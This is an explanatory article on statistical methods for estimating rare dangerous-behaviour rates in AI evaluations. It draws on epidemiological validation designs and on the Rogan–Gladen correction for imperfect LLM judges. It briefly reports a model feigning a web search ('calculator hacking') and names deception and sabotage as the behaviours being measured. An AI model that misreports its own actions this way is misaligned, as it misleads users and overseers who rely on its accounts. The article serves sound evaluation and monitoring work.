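# Internal and external validation for estimating rare failure rates in frontier model evaluations

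## The estimation problem and the four validation designs

Developers and outside auditors use frontier model evaluations to test what the most capable AI systems can do and how they behave. Many of these evaluations test for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving a user or sabotaging a task. One confirmed case shows that a model is capable of the behaviour. Deciding whether to release a model or how to monitor it usually also requires knowing in what share of its conversations or tasks the behaviour occurs.

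To estimate how often a model shows a dangerous behaviour, an evaluator collects many transcripts, which are records of the model's conversations or task attempts. A transcript that shows the behaviour counts as a *failure*, and the true share of transcripts that are failures is the *failure rate*, θ (theta). Estimating θ is hard when failures are rare, the automated system that looks for them makes mistakes, and expert review costs too much to cover more than a small fraction of the transcripts.

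Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) faced all of these difficulties in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, when they estimated misbehaviour rates for OpenAI's GPT-5 series from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. "Calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, occurred at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 with GPT-5.4. The researchers put their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000. They warn that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million; the chance of seeing it even once is about 10%. Yet heavy use can make such an event nearly certain, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out.

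A team of experts cannot read 1.3 million conversations, so Williams and colleagues had another language model grade them. They describe their graders as validated but possibly imperfect. An automated classifier used this way is called a *judge*. A *gold label* is the most reliable verdict available on a transcript, usually from expert review, and evaluators generally treat it as the truth. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) formalises the usual compromise, in which the evaluator estimates θ by combining a small set of transcripts that have both gold and judge labels with a far larger set that have only judge labels.

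### How a judge errs when failures are rare

The judge's *sensitivity*, s, is the share of true failures it flags, and its *false-positive rate*, α (alpha), is the share of non-failures it flags. Medical writers more often quote the *specificity*, which is 1 − α.

In an example evaluation, 50 of the 50,000 transcripts (the *main set*) are failures, so θ = 0.1%. The judge has s = 0.8 and α = 0.005, so it flags 40 of the 50 failures and raises about 250 false alarms on the other 49,950 transcripts.

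| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Non-failures | 250 | 49,700 | 49,950 |
| Total | 290 | 49,710 | 50,000 |

The evaluator sees only the bottom row. The share of transcripts that the judge flags, q, is

q = sθ + α(1 − θ) = 0.0008 + 0.0050 = 0.0058.

Using q as the failure rate would give 0.58%, nearly six times the true rate. *Precision*, which epidemiologists call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged transcripts that are true failures. Here it equals sθ/q, or 40/290, which is only about 14% even though the judge is right about 99.5% of non-failures.

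The excess of q over θ comes from false positives. The ratio q/θ is s + α(1 − θ)/θ, which here is 0.8 + 5.0 = 5.8. The sensitivity term s is at most 1, but the false-positive term grows without limit as θ shrinks. A judge that caught every failure would raise the ratio to 6.0, while halving α would reduce it to 3.3. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also finds that the labeller's false-positive rate dominates the error when breaches of content policy are rare.

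Precision also changes with the failure rate, even if the judge stays the same. If 5,000 of the 50,000 transcripts were failures, this judge would flag 4,000 of those 5,000 and raise 225 false alarms, for a precision of 95%.

Early surveys of COVID-19 antibodies had the same problem, with a test much like the judge in the example. For the survey in Santa Clara County, California, *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* uses a sensitivity of 81.8% and a specificity of 99.5%, with a 95% interval for the specificity from 98.8% to 99.8%. Even this narrow interval corresponds to between 100 and 600 false alarms among the example's 49,950 non-failures. In the survey itself, the plausible values for precision covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

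An evaluator can measure precision by having experts review all 290 flagged transcripts. The review would confirm 40 failures but miss the other 10, which are among the 49,710 unflagged transcripts. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a study of detectors for psychological risk in chatbot conversations, has the same limitation. Human reviewers checked the positive predictions and put precision at 65.6% for a simple linear classifier and 96.6% for a cascade that adds a language-model check. The study had no representative sample of all responses, so it could not estimate how many cases the detectors missed or how common cases were overall.

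An evaluator who knew s and α could calculate θ from q with a short correction formula. Those values have to come from *validation data*, a set of transcripts on which somebody has checked the judge's verdicts.

### Where the validation data come from

*Internal validation* means learning the judge's errors from a subset of the main set. *External validation* means learning them from transcripts outside the main set. In either place the evaluator may have true measurements, which here are gold labels, or only *repeated measures*: several error-prone labels on the same item, with no gold label. Agami (2022), in *Correcting for Measurement Error in Segmented Cox Model*, crosses these two distinctions to get four designs for epidemiology. Applied to the 50,000 transcripts, with 600 as an arbitrary sample size, they look like this:

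| | Inside the main set | Outside the main set |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | Experts label 600 of the 50,000 transcripts | Experts label 600 transcripts from an earlier evaluation |
| Repeated measures | Several judges, or several runs of one judge, label 600 of the 50,000 | Several judges or runs label 600 transcripts from an earlier evaluation |

Internal data show how the judge errs on the transcripts being evaluated. External data can be cheaper because one labelled set can serve many evaluations, and the evaluator can choose a set with many failures. In Agami's simulation, external repeated measures performed best for a rare disease, but the measurement error was in a risk factor, whereas a judge's error is in the rare outcome itself.

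For internal validation with true measurements, Nab, van Smeden and colleagues (2021), in *mecor*, give the example of body fat. Measuring the fat around the organs is too expensive to do for every participant, so a study records everyone's waist circumference and takes the true measurement in a random subset. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, did the equivalent with 20,000 real conversations between users and Ash, a mental-health chatbot. A judge looked for signs of suicide risk or self-injury, and clinicians carried out a blinded review of 600 conversations drawn at random. They found 6 positive cases. The judge had flagged all 6, along with 5 of the other 594, which gives an observed sensitivity of 100%, a false-positive rate of 0.8% and a precision of 6/11. Six cases are very few, and the 95% interval for the sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%. (The positives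 were disclosures by users, not misconduct by the chatbot, but the design is the same.)

Nab and colleagues illustrate external validation with a trial of iron supplements for pregnant women. The trial measures haemoglobin in capillary blood, although venous blood is the reference, and takes the relation between the two from a separate group in whom researchers measured both. According to Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, many evaluations of AI agents similarly estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity once, on a hand-labelled sample, and then apply both estimates to every agent. This assumes *transportability*, meaning that error rates estimated on one set also hold on another.

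Researchers can use repeated measures when they have no true values to compare against. The Framingham Heart Study, another example from Nab and colleagues, measured its participants' cholesterol, blood glucose and blood pressure more than once, and the scatter between one person's readings shows how noisy a single reading is. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) scored language models on a Norwegian safety test for which they had no gold labels. They gave the same transcripts to judge models of several sizes and compared the verdicts. The smallest judge gave a mild or passing grade to 44% of the cases that the largest rated critical or high. This figure measures disagreement between the two judges, and the largest may itself be wrong.

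The same design becomes external when the repeated measurements come from elsewhere. A new cohort with one cholesterol reading per person might borrow the scatter between repeated readings from Framingham. An evaluator using language-model judges could likewise borrow figures from *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which reports repeated runs on two public benchmarks. On one of them, MT-Bench, the small model Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect agreement between runs. Yet it changed its verdict on 19% of the items when the two answers swapped places, so high reliability doesn't rule out that a judge is responding to something irrelevant.

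Internal and external *validity*, unlike validation, are qualities of a study's conclusions. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) links bias in internal validity to differences between treatment groups, for example through confounding, and bias in external validity to differences between the people in the study and the population of interest. Clinical researchers also use "internal validation" and "external validation" for tests of a prediction model. In *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data*, a review of 29 studies, internal validation means methods such as splitting or resampling the development data, and external validation typically means trying the model at a different hospital. Researchers run these tests to find out how well the model predicts. An evaluator with an imperfect judge also wants the judge's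 error rates in order to correct a count.

### What a sample without failures shows

Gold labels can bound θ without a judge. Suppose experts read n randomly chosen transcripts and find no failures. If the failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. The *rule of three* therefore takes 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug-safety specialists use the rule, as regulators require, for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials.

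Stamatis and colleagues applied the rule to their random sample. The chatbot did not leave any at-risk user without crisis resources in the 600 conversations, so the rate of such lapses is below 3/600, or 0.5%, with 95% confidence. In the running example, a bound of 0.5% would be five times the true failure rate. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would require experts to read 3,000 transcripts and find no failures, which would happen only about 5% of the time if θ is 0.1%.

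The absence of flags is much weaker evidence than the absence of failures. If a judge flags nothing in n transcripts, the rule bounds q at 3/n. Since q is at least sθ, the bound on θ is 3/(sn), which is five times looser than 3/n for a judge with s = 0.2. An evaluator who does not know s cannot bound θ. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge checking a deployed transaction agent had roughly that sensitivity. The judge flagged nothing in one part of the data, and the study concludes that a 0% flag rate cannot bound the true rate without independent human labels.

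### Mean square error

Comparing designs takes a measure of how far an estimate tends to fall from the truth. *Mean square error* is the average squared distance between the estimate and θ over many imagined repetitions of the study, and it splits exactly into two parts:

mean square error = variance + bias².

Bias is the gap between the average estimate and the truth, and variance measures the scatter of the estimates around their own average. Taking the square root converts the result back to percentage points.

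In the running example, the uncorrected flagged share from 50,000 transcripts has a standard deviation of about 0.03 percentage points and a bias of 0.48 points. Its root mean square error is also 0.48 points, nearly all of it from bias. An estimate from 600 randomly chosen transcripts labeled by experts, without the judge, has no bias and a standard deviation of 0.13 points, so its root mean square error is 0.13 points. The expert estimate is therefore more accurate than the one from 50,000 uncorrected judge verdicts, though its typical error is still larger than the failure rate.

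Accepting some bias can improve an estimate if it reduces variance. Shen and colleagues confine the judge's error rates to a range they derive from the gold labels. The resulting estimate may be slightly biased, but it varies less, and they report a mean squared error up to roughly 9% lower than that of comparable methods.

Mean square error also has a weakness when failures are rare. An evaluator who ignored all data and always answered "zero" would have no variance and a bias of 0.10 points, and so would score better than the one with 600 gold labels, even though that answer would be unacceptable in a safety assessment. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* argues for measures that reflect the consequences of error in each direction, since an underestimate can miss a real failure mode while an overestimate can raise false alarms or misdirect auditing effort.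 Alongside mean square error, Agami's simulation reports bias and how often the 95% confidence intervals contain the true value, and the evaluator who always answers "zero" would fail on both.

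## The epidemiological result on rare diseases

Agami favoured external repeated measures for a rare disease after simulating cohort studies, in which researchers follow people over time and relate an exposure, such as air pollution, to an illness. When the disease was common, internal validation with true measurements gave the smallest mean square error.

The Hebrew University's research catalogue lists Agami's paper as unpublished. Agami, Zucker and Spiegelman (2018) had already developed its statistical model and most of the correction methods in *Estimation in the Cox Survival Regression Model with Covariate Measurement Error*, and the *Biometrical Journal* published that work in 2020. They used external repeated measures throughout. The 2022 study reuses their simulation settings and adds the other three designs.

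### A risk that steepens at a threshold

The *Cox model* describes how an exposure changes a person's *hazard*, which is the chance of falling ill in the next short interval for someone who is still well. In the standard model, each extra unit of exposure multiplies the hazard by the same factor. For some exposures the factor changes at a certain level, the *changepoint*. Agami and colleagues give the example of alcohol and cardiovascular disease, where earlier research found a protective effect up to 15 grams a day and a harmful one above that. A Cox model with a changepoint τ (tau) looks like this:

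hazard = baseline hazard × exp(βX + ω(X − τ)₊)

Here X is the true exposure, and (X − τ)₊ is the amount by which X exceeds the changepoint τ, or zero if it does not. The simulation sets β = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405 and ω = ln 2 ≈ 0.693, so one extra unit of exposure multiplies the hazard by 1.5 below the changepoint and by 3 above it. The analyst knows τ and has to estimate β and ω.

For most people in the cohort, researchers have only an error-prone *surrogate*, W. The simulation uses the *classical error model*:

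W = X + U

U is random noise that averages zero whatever the true exposure. X and U are independent and normally distributed. X has a variance of 1, and U has a variance of 0.56, 1.77 or 5.25, which makes the correlation between X and W 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4, respectively.

Noise of this kind flattens the apparent effect of the exposure. The people with the highest readings include some whose exposure is really high and some whose noise happened to be large, so as a group their true exposure is closer to the average than their readings suggest. The *attenuation factor*, λ, measures the shrinkage:

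λ = variance of X / (variance of X + variance of U)

λ is 0.64, 0.36 and 0.16 at correlations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. In an ordinary linear regression, the uncorrected slope is λ times the true slope, so at a correlation of 0.4 an analyst would estimate the effect at only 16% of its true size.

Repeated measures are enough to estimate λ. Two readings of one person share the same X, so their difference contains only noise, and its variance is twice that of U. This works because the noise is independent between readings and averages zero. A judge's yes-or-no errors cannot average zero, because every error on a failure is a miss and every error on a non-failure is a false flag.

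### Averaging the exposure or averaging the risk

*Regression calibration* replaces each reading with the best guess of the true exposure behind it, then fits the model as if the guesses were true values. If the average exposure is μ, the best guess is (1 − λ)μ + λW. For example, if the correlation is 0.8, λ is 0.64, so with an average of zero, a reading of 2 becomes 1.28. An analyst can also fit the model to the raw readings and then correct the coefficients. Thurston and colleagues showed in 2003 that both methods give the same coefficients under broad conditions when the validation data are external.

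Using the best guess of a person's true exposure, X, can underestimate their excess over the changepoint. Suppose the changepoint is at the median exposure, zero, and a person's reading is also zero. The best guess of X is zero, so the simple version of regression calibration (RC1) estimates the excess as zero. But the true exposure could be on either side of the changepoint. At a correlation of 0.8, it has a standard deviation of 0.6 around the guess, so the average excess is 0.24. The improved version (RC2) uses this average.

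The *induced relative risk* method averages the risk itself over all the true exposures that could lie behind a reading. The result is higher because the hazard rises exponentially with exposure, so people with more exposure than the guess raise the average more than the others lower it. For the person with a reading of zero, the relative risk is 1.00 under RC1, 1.18 under RC2, and 1.34 under the induced relative risk method.

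The averaging assumes that illness is rare. If half the cohort falls ill, highly exposed people leave the healthy group sooner, and those who remain have lower exposures than their readings imply. Agami and colleagues studied the original method (RR1) and a version (RR2) that estimates the remaining bias by recomputing the result on randomly reweighted data. RR2 was one of the two best methods in their simulations.

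### Results for the common and the rare disease

The common-disease scenario has a cohort of 3,000 people, half of whom fall ill. The rare-disease scenario has a cohort of 50,000, of whom 3% fall ill. Every validation sample contains 500 people, each with one reading and one true value in the designs with true measurements, or two readings in the other designs. Agami placed the changepoint at the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th or 90th percentile of exposure and ran 1,000 replications of each scenario.

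The appendix gives these mean square errors for β, with the changepoint at the median and RC2 as the correction method:

| Disease | Correlation | External, truth | Internal, truth | External, repeats | Internal, repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.8 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| Common | 0.6 | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.032 | 0.046 |
| Common | 0.4 | 0.118 | 0.024 | 0.229 | 0.248 |
| Rare | 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
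| Rare | 0.6 | 0.082 | 0.092 | 0.077 | 0.084 |
| Rare | 0.4 | 0.191 | 0.350 | 0.245 | 0.315 |

For the common disease, internal truth is clearly the best design, and its advantage grows as the readings get noisier. At a correlation of 0.4, its mean square error is about a fifth of that of external truth.

The rare disease has no such winner. At a correlation of 0.8, external repeats lead by 0.001, or about 3%. With 1,000 replications, chance alone moves each of these figures by around 4%. (If all four designs used the same simulated cohorts, the differences between them would be less noisy than that.)

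Much of the rare-disease error comes from the correction method rather than the validation data. At a correlation of 0.8, RC2 overestimates β by 32% to 33% in every design, and the square of this bias makes up 0.017 to 0.018 of the mean square error of about 0.031. RR2 removes nearly all of the bias, and the mean square error falls to 0.014 with external repeats and 0.017 with each of the other designs. Changing the correction method therefore roughly halves the error, while changing the validation design reduces it by less than a fifth.

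That gap between 0.014 and 0.017 is still the clearest evidence for external repeats at this changepoint and correlation. The pattern across the other changepoints is similar but weak. Five changepoints, four correction methods and two coefficients give 40 comparisons of the designs at a correlation of 0.8. External repeats have the lowest mean square error in 16 of them and tie for the lowest, to three decimal places, in 13 more. The comparisons are not independent, because a lucky set of simulated data can favour one design under several methods at once.

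The coverage of the confidence intervals also depends more on the method than on the design. With RC2, the nominal 95% intervals for β contained the true value in 80% of replications for external repeats and in 76% to 77% for the other designs. With RR1, all four designs reached 95% or more. Agami's abstract also mentions narrower intervals, but the appendix lists only how often the intervals contain the true value, not their widths.

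### Rarity and the share of people validated

Both scenarios have about 1,500 cases of disease (3,000 × 0.5 and 50,000 × 0.03). They differ in incidence and in the share of the cohort that the 500 validated people represent.

| | Common disease | Rare disease |
|---|---|---|
| People in the cohort | 3,000 | 50,000 |
| Cases | about 1,500 | about 1,500 |
| Share of the cohort in an internal sample | 17% | 1% |
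| Cases in an internal sample | about 250 | about 15 |

This matters because an analyst can use an internal sample with true measurements both to learn how readings relate to true exposures and to put true exposures directly into the model. The true exposure is known for a sixth of the cases in the common-disease cohort but only one in a hundred in the rare-disease cohort, so an internal sample has little advantage over an external one when the disease is rare.

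The simulation therefore cannot separate the effect of rarity from the effect of validating a smaller share of the cohort. Agami did not run two scenarios that would help to separate them. One is a common disease with 500 of 50,000 people validated, and the other is a rare disease with 17% of the cohort validated, or about 8,300 people. If internal truth lost its lead in the first scenario and kept it in the second, the validated share would explain the result.

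Another simulation shows that the validated share can matter even when the outcome is not a disease. *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction* (Nab, van Smeden and colleagues, 2021) studied the relation between fat around the organs and insulin resistance, a continuous measure with no cases to count. It compared ways of choosing which participants get the expensive fat scan. Scanning the people with the smallest and largest waists was 12% more efficient than scanning people at random when 40% of participants were scanned, and 36% more efficient when only 10% were, but it gave more bias and lower coverage. The study compares ways of choosing whom to validate within a cohort, so it does not settle whether internal or external data are better, but it makes the validated share a plausible reason for Agami's reversal.

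A 3% rate is also high for a safety evaluation. The running example has as many transcripts as the rare-disease cohort has people, but only 50 of them are failures, so a random sample of 500 transcripts would contain 0.5 failures on average.

### The value of a true measurement

Nothing in statistical theory suggests that two noisy readings should beat a true value and a reading in an external sample of the same size. Write R for the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the true exposure, and m for the number of people in the sample. When everything is normally distributed, the variance of the estimated ln R is approximately

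4/m with true values, and (2 + R)²/m with two repeats.

The two are nearly equal when there is little noise, and repeats fall further behind as R grows. For 500 people the formulas give these standard errors for the attenuation factor:

| Correlation | λ | Standard error, truth | Standard error, repeats | Price at which repeats break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 2.3 readings |
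| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 6.1 readings |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.012 | 0.044 | 25 readings |

At a correlation of 0.8, repeats and true values both give λ to within about 3% or 4%. An error of that size moves an estimate of β by less than 0.02, which adds less than 0.0003 to a mean square error of about 0.03, so near ties are expected for the rare disease. At a correlation of 0.4, the standard error is 27% of λ with repeats and 7.5% with true values. As expected, external truth then has the lower mean square error in the simulation, 0.191 against 0.245.

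Repeats do have a price advantage. Agami points out that measuring true exposure may cost considerably more than taking surrogate readings, but the simulation gives every design 500 people regardless of cost. The last column of the table shows how many surrogate readings' worth of money a true measurement must cost before spending the same amount on repeats gives an equally precise λ. This break-even price is 25 readings at a correlation of 0.4 but only 2.3 at 0.8, and many medical reference measurements cost far more than 2.3 readings. The argument for repeated measures is therefore strongest when the surrogate is already good, and it doesn't depend on how rare the disease is.

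Epidemiologists had studied costs long before Agami's simulation. Agami cites a 1991 article in *Biometrics* by Spiegelman and Gray on cost-efficient designs for a yes-or-no outcome and an exposure with normally distributed error. A researcher with a fixed budget needs to compare designs by cost. Agami's simulation instead holds the number of people fixed, so its ranking of the designs can neither confirm nor overturn a ranking by cost.

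### Noisy readings and failed fits

Agami's abstract recommends external repeats for rare diseases, but the closing summary recommends them only at correlations of 0.8 and 0.6, and recommends external truth at 0.4. In the 40 rare-disease comparisons at 0.4, external truth has the lowest mean square error in 20, internal truth in 17, internal repeats in 3 and external repeats in none.

At this correlation, with RC2 and a median changepoint, internal truth has a mean square error of 0.350, the worst of the four designs, compared with 0.191 for external truth. This is odd because the internal sample includes each person's reading, true exposure and disease outcome, while the external sample lacks the outcome. An analysis that made full use of the internal data should not do worse.

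The likely cause is that the analysis treats 500 true exposures, which have a variance of 1, the same as 49,500 calibrated guesses, which have a variance of only 0.16 at this correlation. The median estimate of β is 96% too high with internal truth and 66% too high with external truth. An alternative that Nab and colleagues call efficient regression calibration avoids mixing the two kinds of value. It estimates the effect once from the validated people alone and once by regression calibration, then averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one. Agami's comparison does not include this method.

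Many of the fits at a correlation of 0.4 also failed. Agami kept only replications in which the estimates stayed between −4.9 and 4.9, and calculated bias, mean square error and coverage from those. The table gives the share of replications that remained for RC1 with the changepoint at the 10th percentile, the worst case:

| Disease | External, truth | Internal, truth | External, repeats | Internal, repeats |
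|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 15% | 98% | 30% | 31% |
| Rare | 12% | 33% | 27% | 28% |

Mean square errors based on 12% of the replications for one design and 33% for another are not comparable, and Agami cautions that the varying convergence makes these comparisons less reliable. Dropping the most extreme estimates also makes a design look better than it would be in use. For the common disease, internal truth rarely failed, which is consistent with its strength there coming from true exposures for 17% of the cohort. With a median changepoint, at least 96% of replications remained in every design, so failed fits do not explain the figures in the main table.

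### An external sample that matches by design

In the simulation, transportability holds by construction. Agami specifies one exposure distribution and one noise variance in each scenario, with no separate values for the external group. The proofs that the estimates converge on the right answer also assume transportability, and Agami and colleagues state this assumption explicitly for their external repeated measures. Agami acknowledges that the comparability of the two populations may be in doubt in practice, but none of the scenarios includes a mismatch.

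A mismatch can bias the estimate even if the measuring instrument is equally noisy in both groups, because λ also depends on how much the true exposure varies. Suppose the correlation in the main cohort is 0.8, so that λ is 0.64, and the variance of the true exposure is twice as large in the external group. The external data then give a λ of 0.78. In a linear model with a true slope of 0.405, correcting with this value would give 0.33, an underestimate of 18%. A larger external sample would not remove the bias, because it would only estimate the wrong λ more precisely.

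*Transportability of Regression Calibration with External Validation Studies for Measurement Error Correction* (2026) notes that internal validation is often costly and that researchers commonly turn to an independent external study when they cannot do it. They can also combine the two, as Lyles, Zhang and Drews-Botsch did in a 2007 study that compared people with and without a disease. *Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction* (2019) describes such combinations as a way to deal with doubts about transportability, provided that some internal data exist. The 2007 study does not address whether rarity reverses the ranking, but it offers an option that Agami's four-way comparison leaves out.

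Regression calibration also requires the error to be unrelated to the outcome once the true exposure is known. Nab and colleagues found out what can happen otherwise when they tested their methods on 648 people from a Dutch obesity study, all of whom had both a waist measurement and a scan. The scans showed that insulin resistance was 27% higher for each standard deviation of fat around the organs. The researchers then repeatedly resampled the data, hid the scans of about 60% of the people and tried to recover this figure:

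| Analysis, with scans for a random 40% | Estimated increase in insulin resistance |
|---|---|
| Waist measurement, uncorrected | 30% |
| Standard regression calibration | 67% |
| Efficient regression calibration | 31% |
| Only the people with scans | 26% |

The correction made the estimate far worse than no correction. According to the researchers, this happened because waist size also reflects fat under the skin, which is itself related to insulin resistance, so the error in the waist measurement was not independent of the outcome. Standard regression calibration uses the validation sample only to learn how waist size relates to the scan, which an external sample could also provide. The analysis that came closest needed true exposures and outcomes for the same people, which only an internal sample has. This problem cannot arise in Agami's simulation, where the noise is independent of everything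 else, so its results don't reflect the protection that internal validation offers against it.

The simulation also records every illness correctly, so it cannot show how the designs compare when outcomes are recorded incorrectly, as happens when a judge makes an error.

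## When the rare outcome itself is mislabelled

Agami estimated a slope from noisy exposure measurements and correctly recorded illnesses, whereas an evaluator wants to estimate the frequency of an outcome that the judge sometimes mislabels. Rarity therefore affects the error differently. In a linear model, noise in the exposure shrinks the slope by the same factor λ however rare the outcome is. A judge's false positives instead add a nearly fixed amount to the flagged share, which in the running example is five times the failure rate.

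If a test with the judge's error rates had supplied the diagnoses in Agami's rare-disease cohort, it would have found about 1,200 of the 1,500 cases and added about 240 false ones. In the running example, the same error rates give 40 true flags and 250 false ones. Agami's ranking of the validation designs therefore does not apply to the evaluator's problem, where a design's value depends mostly on how precisely it measures the false-positive rate.

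### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Collecting the terms in θ turns the formula for the flagged share, q = sθ + α(1 − θ), into

q = α + (s − α)θ

As θ goes from 0 to 1, q rises in a straight line from α to s. Solving for θ gives

θ = (q − α) / (s − α)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) points out that the correction fails if s equals α. The judge then flags failures and non-failures equally often, so its flags carry no information about θ.

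In the running example, q is 0.005795 before rounding, and the correction gives (0.005795 − 0.005) / 0.795 = 0.001, the true rate. However, the numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers. If the evaluator overestimates α by a tenth, at 0.0055, the estimate drops to 0.00037, 63% too low. Overestimating s by a tenth, at 0.88, gives 0.00091, only 9% too low.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the same correction to language-model judges. They count correct answers instead of failures, so their symbols need converting:

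| Their symbol | Meaning | Equivalent here |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Share of answers that are correct | 1 − θ |
| p | Share of answers that the judge marks correct | 1 − q |
| q₁ | Share of correct answers that the judge marks correct | 1 − α |
| q₀ | Share of incorrect answers that the judge marks incorrect | s |

Their estimator, (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1), becomes (s − q) / (s − α), which is one minus the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the failure rate, as expected.

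### Where the uncertainty comes from

The evaluator has to estimate all three inputs. Let N be the number of transcripts that the judge scores, n₁ the number of labelled failures used to estimate s, and n₀ the number of labelled non-failures used to estimate α. If the three samples are independent, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[ q(1 − q)/N + θ²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²α(1 − α)/n₀ ] / (s − α)²

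Each term is the variance of one estimated share times the square of a multiplier, which is the change in the estimate per unit of small error in that share. For α, the multiplier has size (1 − θ)/(s − α), or 1.26 in the running example. For s, it is θ/(s − α), or about 0.001.

If the evaluator knew s and α exactly, only the flag-rate term of the variance would remain. Its square root, the standard error, would be about 0.0004, against a θ of 0.001. If the evaluator has to estimate α from 500 labelled non-failures, the standard error rises to about 0.004, four times θ. The next table repeats the calculation for other failure rates, with s estimated from 100 labelled failures. Each middle column shows the standard error, in percentage points, if only one input were uncertain.

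| True θ | Flag rate | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | All three | All three, as a multiple of θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 0.01% | 0.04 | 0.0005 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 40 |

At a 10% failure rate, sensitivity is the largest source of uncertainty. At 1% and below, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, and the standard error stays at about 0.4 points however rare failures become. Running the judge on more transcripts hardly helps, because that reduces only the uncertainty in the flag rate. The evaluator in the running example would need about 9,600 labelled non-failures to reduce the standard error to 0.1 points, which is still as large as θ.

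In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit, using a judge whose error rates have to be estimated. They prove that with a large judge-labelled set, a test using estimated error rates is always more likely to miss an acceptable model than one using the true rates. They call this loss the "oracle gap". In the running example, having to estimate the error rates increases the standard error tenfold.

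A small group of known negatives can cause the same problem in medicine. Edwards and colleagues estimate the prevalence of HIV among pregnant women in an East African survey. A rapid test was positive for 12 of 225 women, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the test had a sensitivity of 94.1% and gave 1 false positive among 32 women without HIV. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from estimating the false positive rate from those 32 women.

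### Negative estimates

The correction gives a negative failure rate whenever the estimated α exceeds the flagged share. This happens easily when failures are rare. Among 500 non-failures, the judge in the running example raises 2.5 false flags on average, but the actual number varies. The table shows the result for each number of false flags, with the 290 flags in the main set and a sensitivity of 0.8 held fixed.

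| False flags among 500 non-failures | Probability | Estimated α | Estimated θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 0% | 0.73% |
| 1 | 20% | 0.2% | 0.48% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.4% | 0.23% |
| 3 | 21% | 0.6% | −0.03% |
| 4 | 13% | 0.8% | −0.28% |
| 5 or more | 11% | 1.0% or more | −0.53% or less |

The estimate is negative 46% of the time. It also cannot equal the true value of 0.1%, because one extra false flag changes it by about 0.25 percentage points.

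*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers in practice replace a negative estimate with zero. This *truncation* avoids an impossible answer but biases the estimate upwards, because it removes the negative errors that balance the positive ones. In the table above, the average estimate is about 0.10% before truncation and 0.21% after. With truncation, nearly half of such evaluations would report a failure rate of zero for a model with 50 failures in 50,000 transcripts.

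Edwards and colleagues note that a negative estimate can arise because the validation data don't apply to the main study. If a judge raises fewer false alarms on the main set than on the validation set, the evaluator subtracts too much. But with 500 non-failures, chance alone produces negative estimates so often that a single one is little evidence of a mismatch.

### Confidence intervals when α is uncertain

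In the first version of the Santa Clara antibody survey, 50 of about 3,300 participants tested positive. To measure false positives, the researchers tested 401 known negatives, including blood samples from before the pandemic, and 2 tested positive. DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence*, calculated a corrected prevalence of 1.2% and a standard 95% interval from 0.3% to 2.2%. They then simulated the survey 100,000 times, treating the estimated rates as the truth. The standard interval contained the true prevalence in only 90% of the simulations. In further simulations, coverage fell sharply when the survey had fewer known negatives or a lower share of positive tests. A more cautious method produced intervals that contained the true prevalence essentially every time but were 46% longer.

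Eran Bendavid, the survey's first author, later reanalysed it with Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020). They used validation counts from an early version, with 3 false positives among 371 known negatives. All but one of their intervals for prevalence included zero, and the exception came from a method that excludes zero by construction. They describe far more extensive validation data that became available later. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) also finds that a prevalence of zero is plausible if the false-positive rate is high enough. In its analysis, lowering the false-positive rate by one percentage point raises the estimated prevalence by about 1.3 points, close to the multiplier of 1.26 in the running example.

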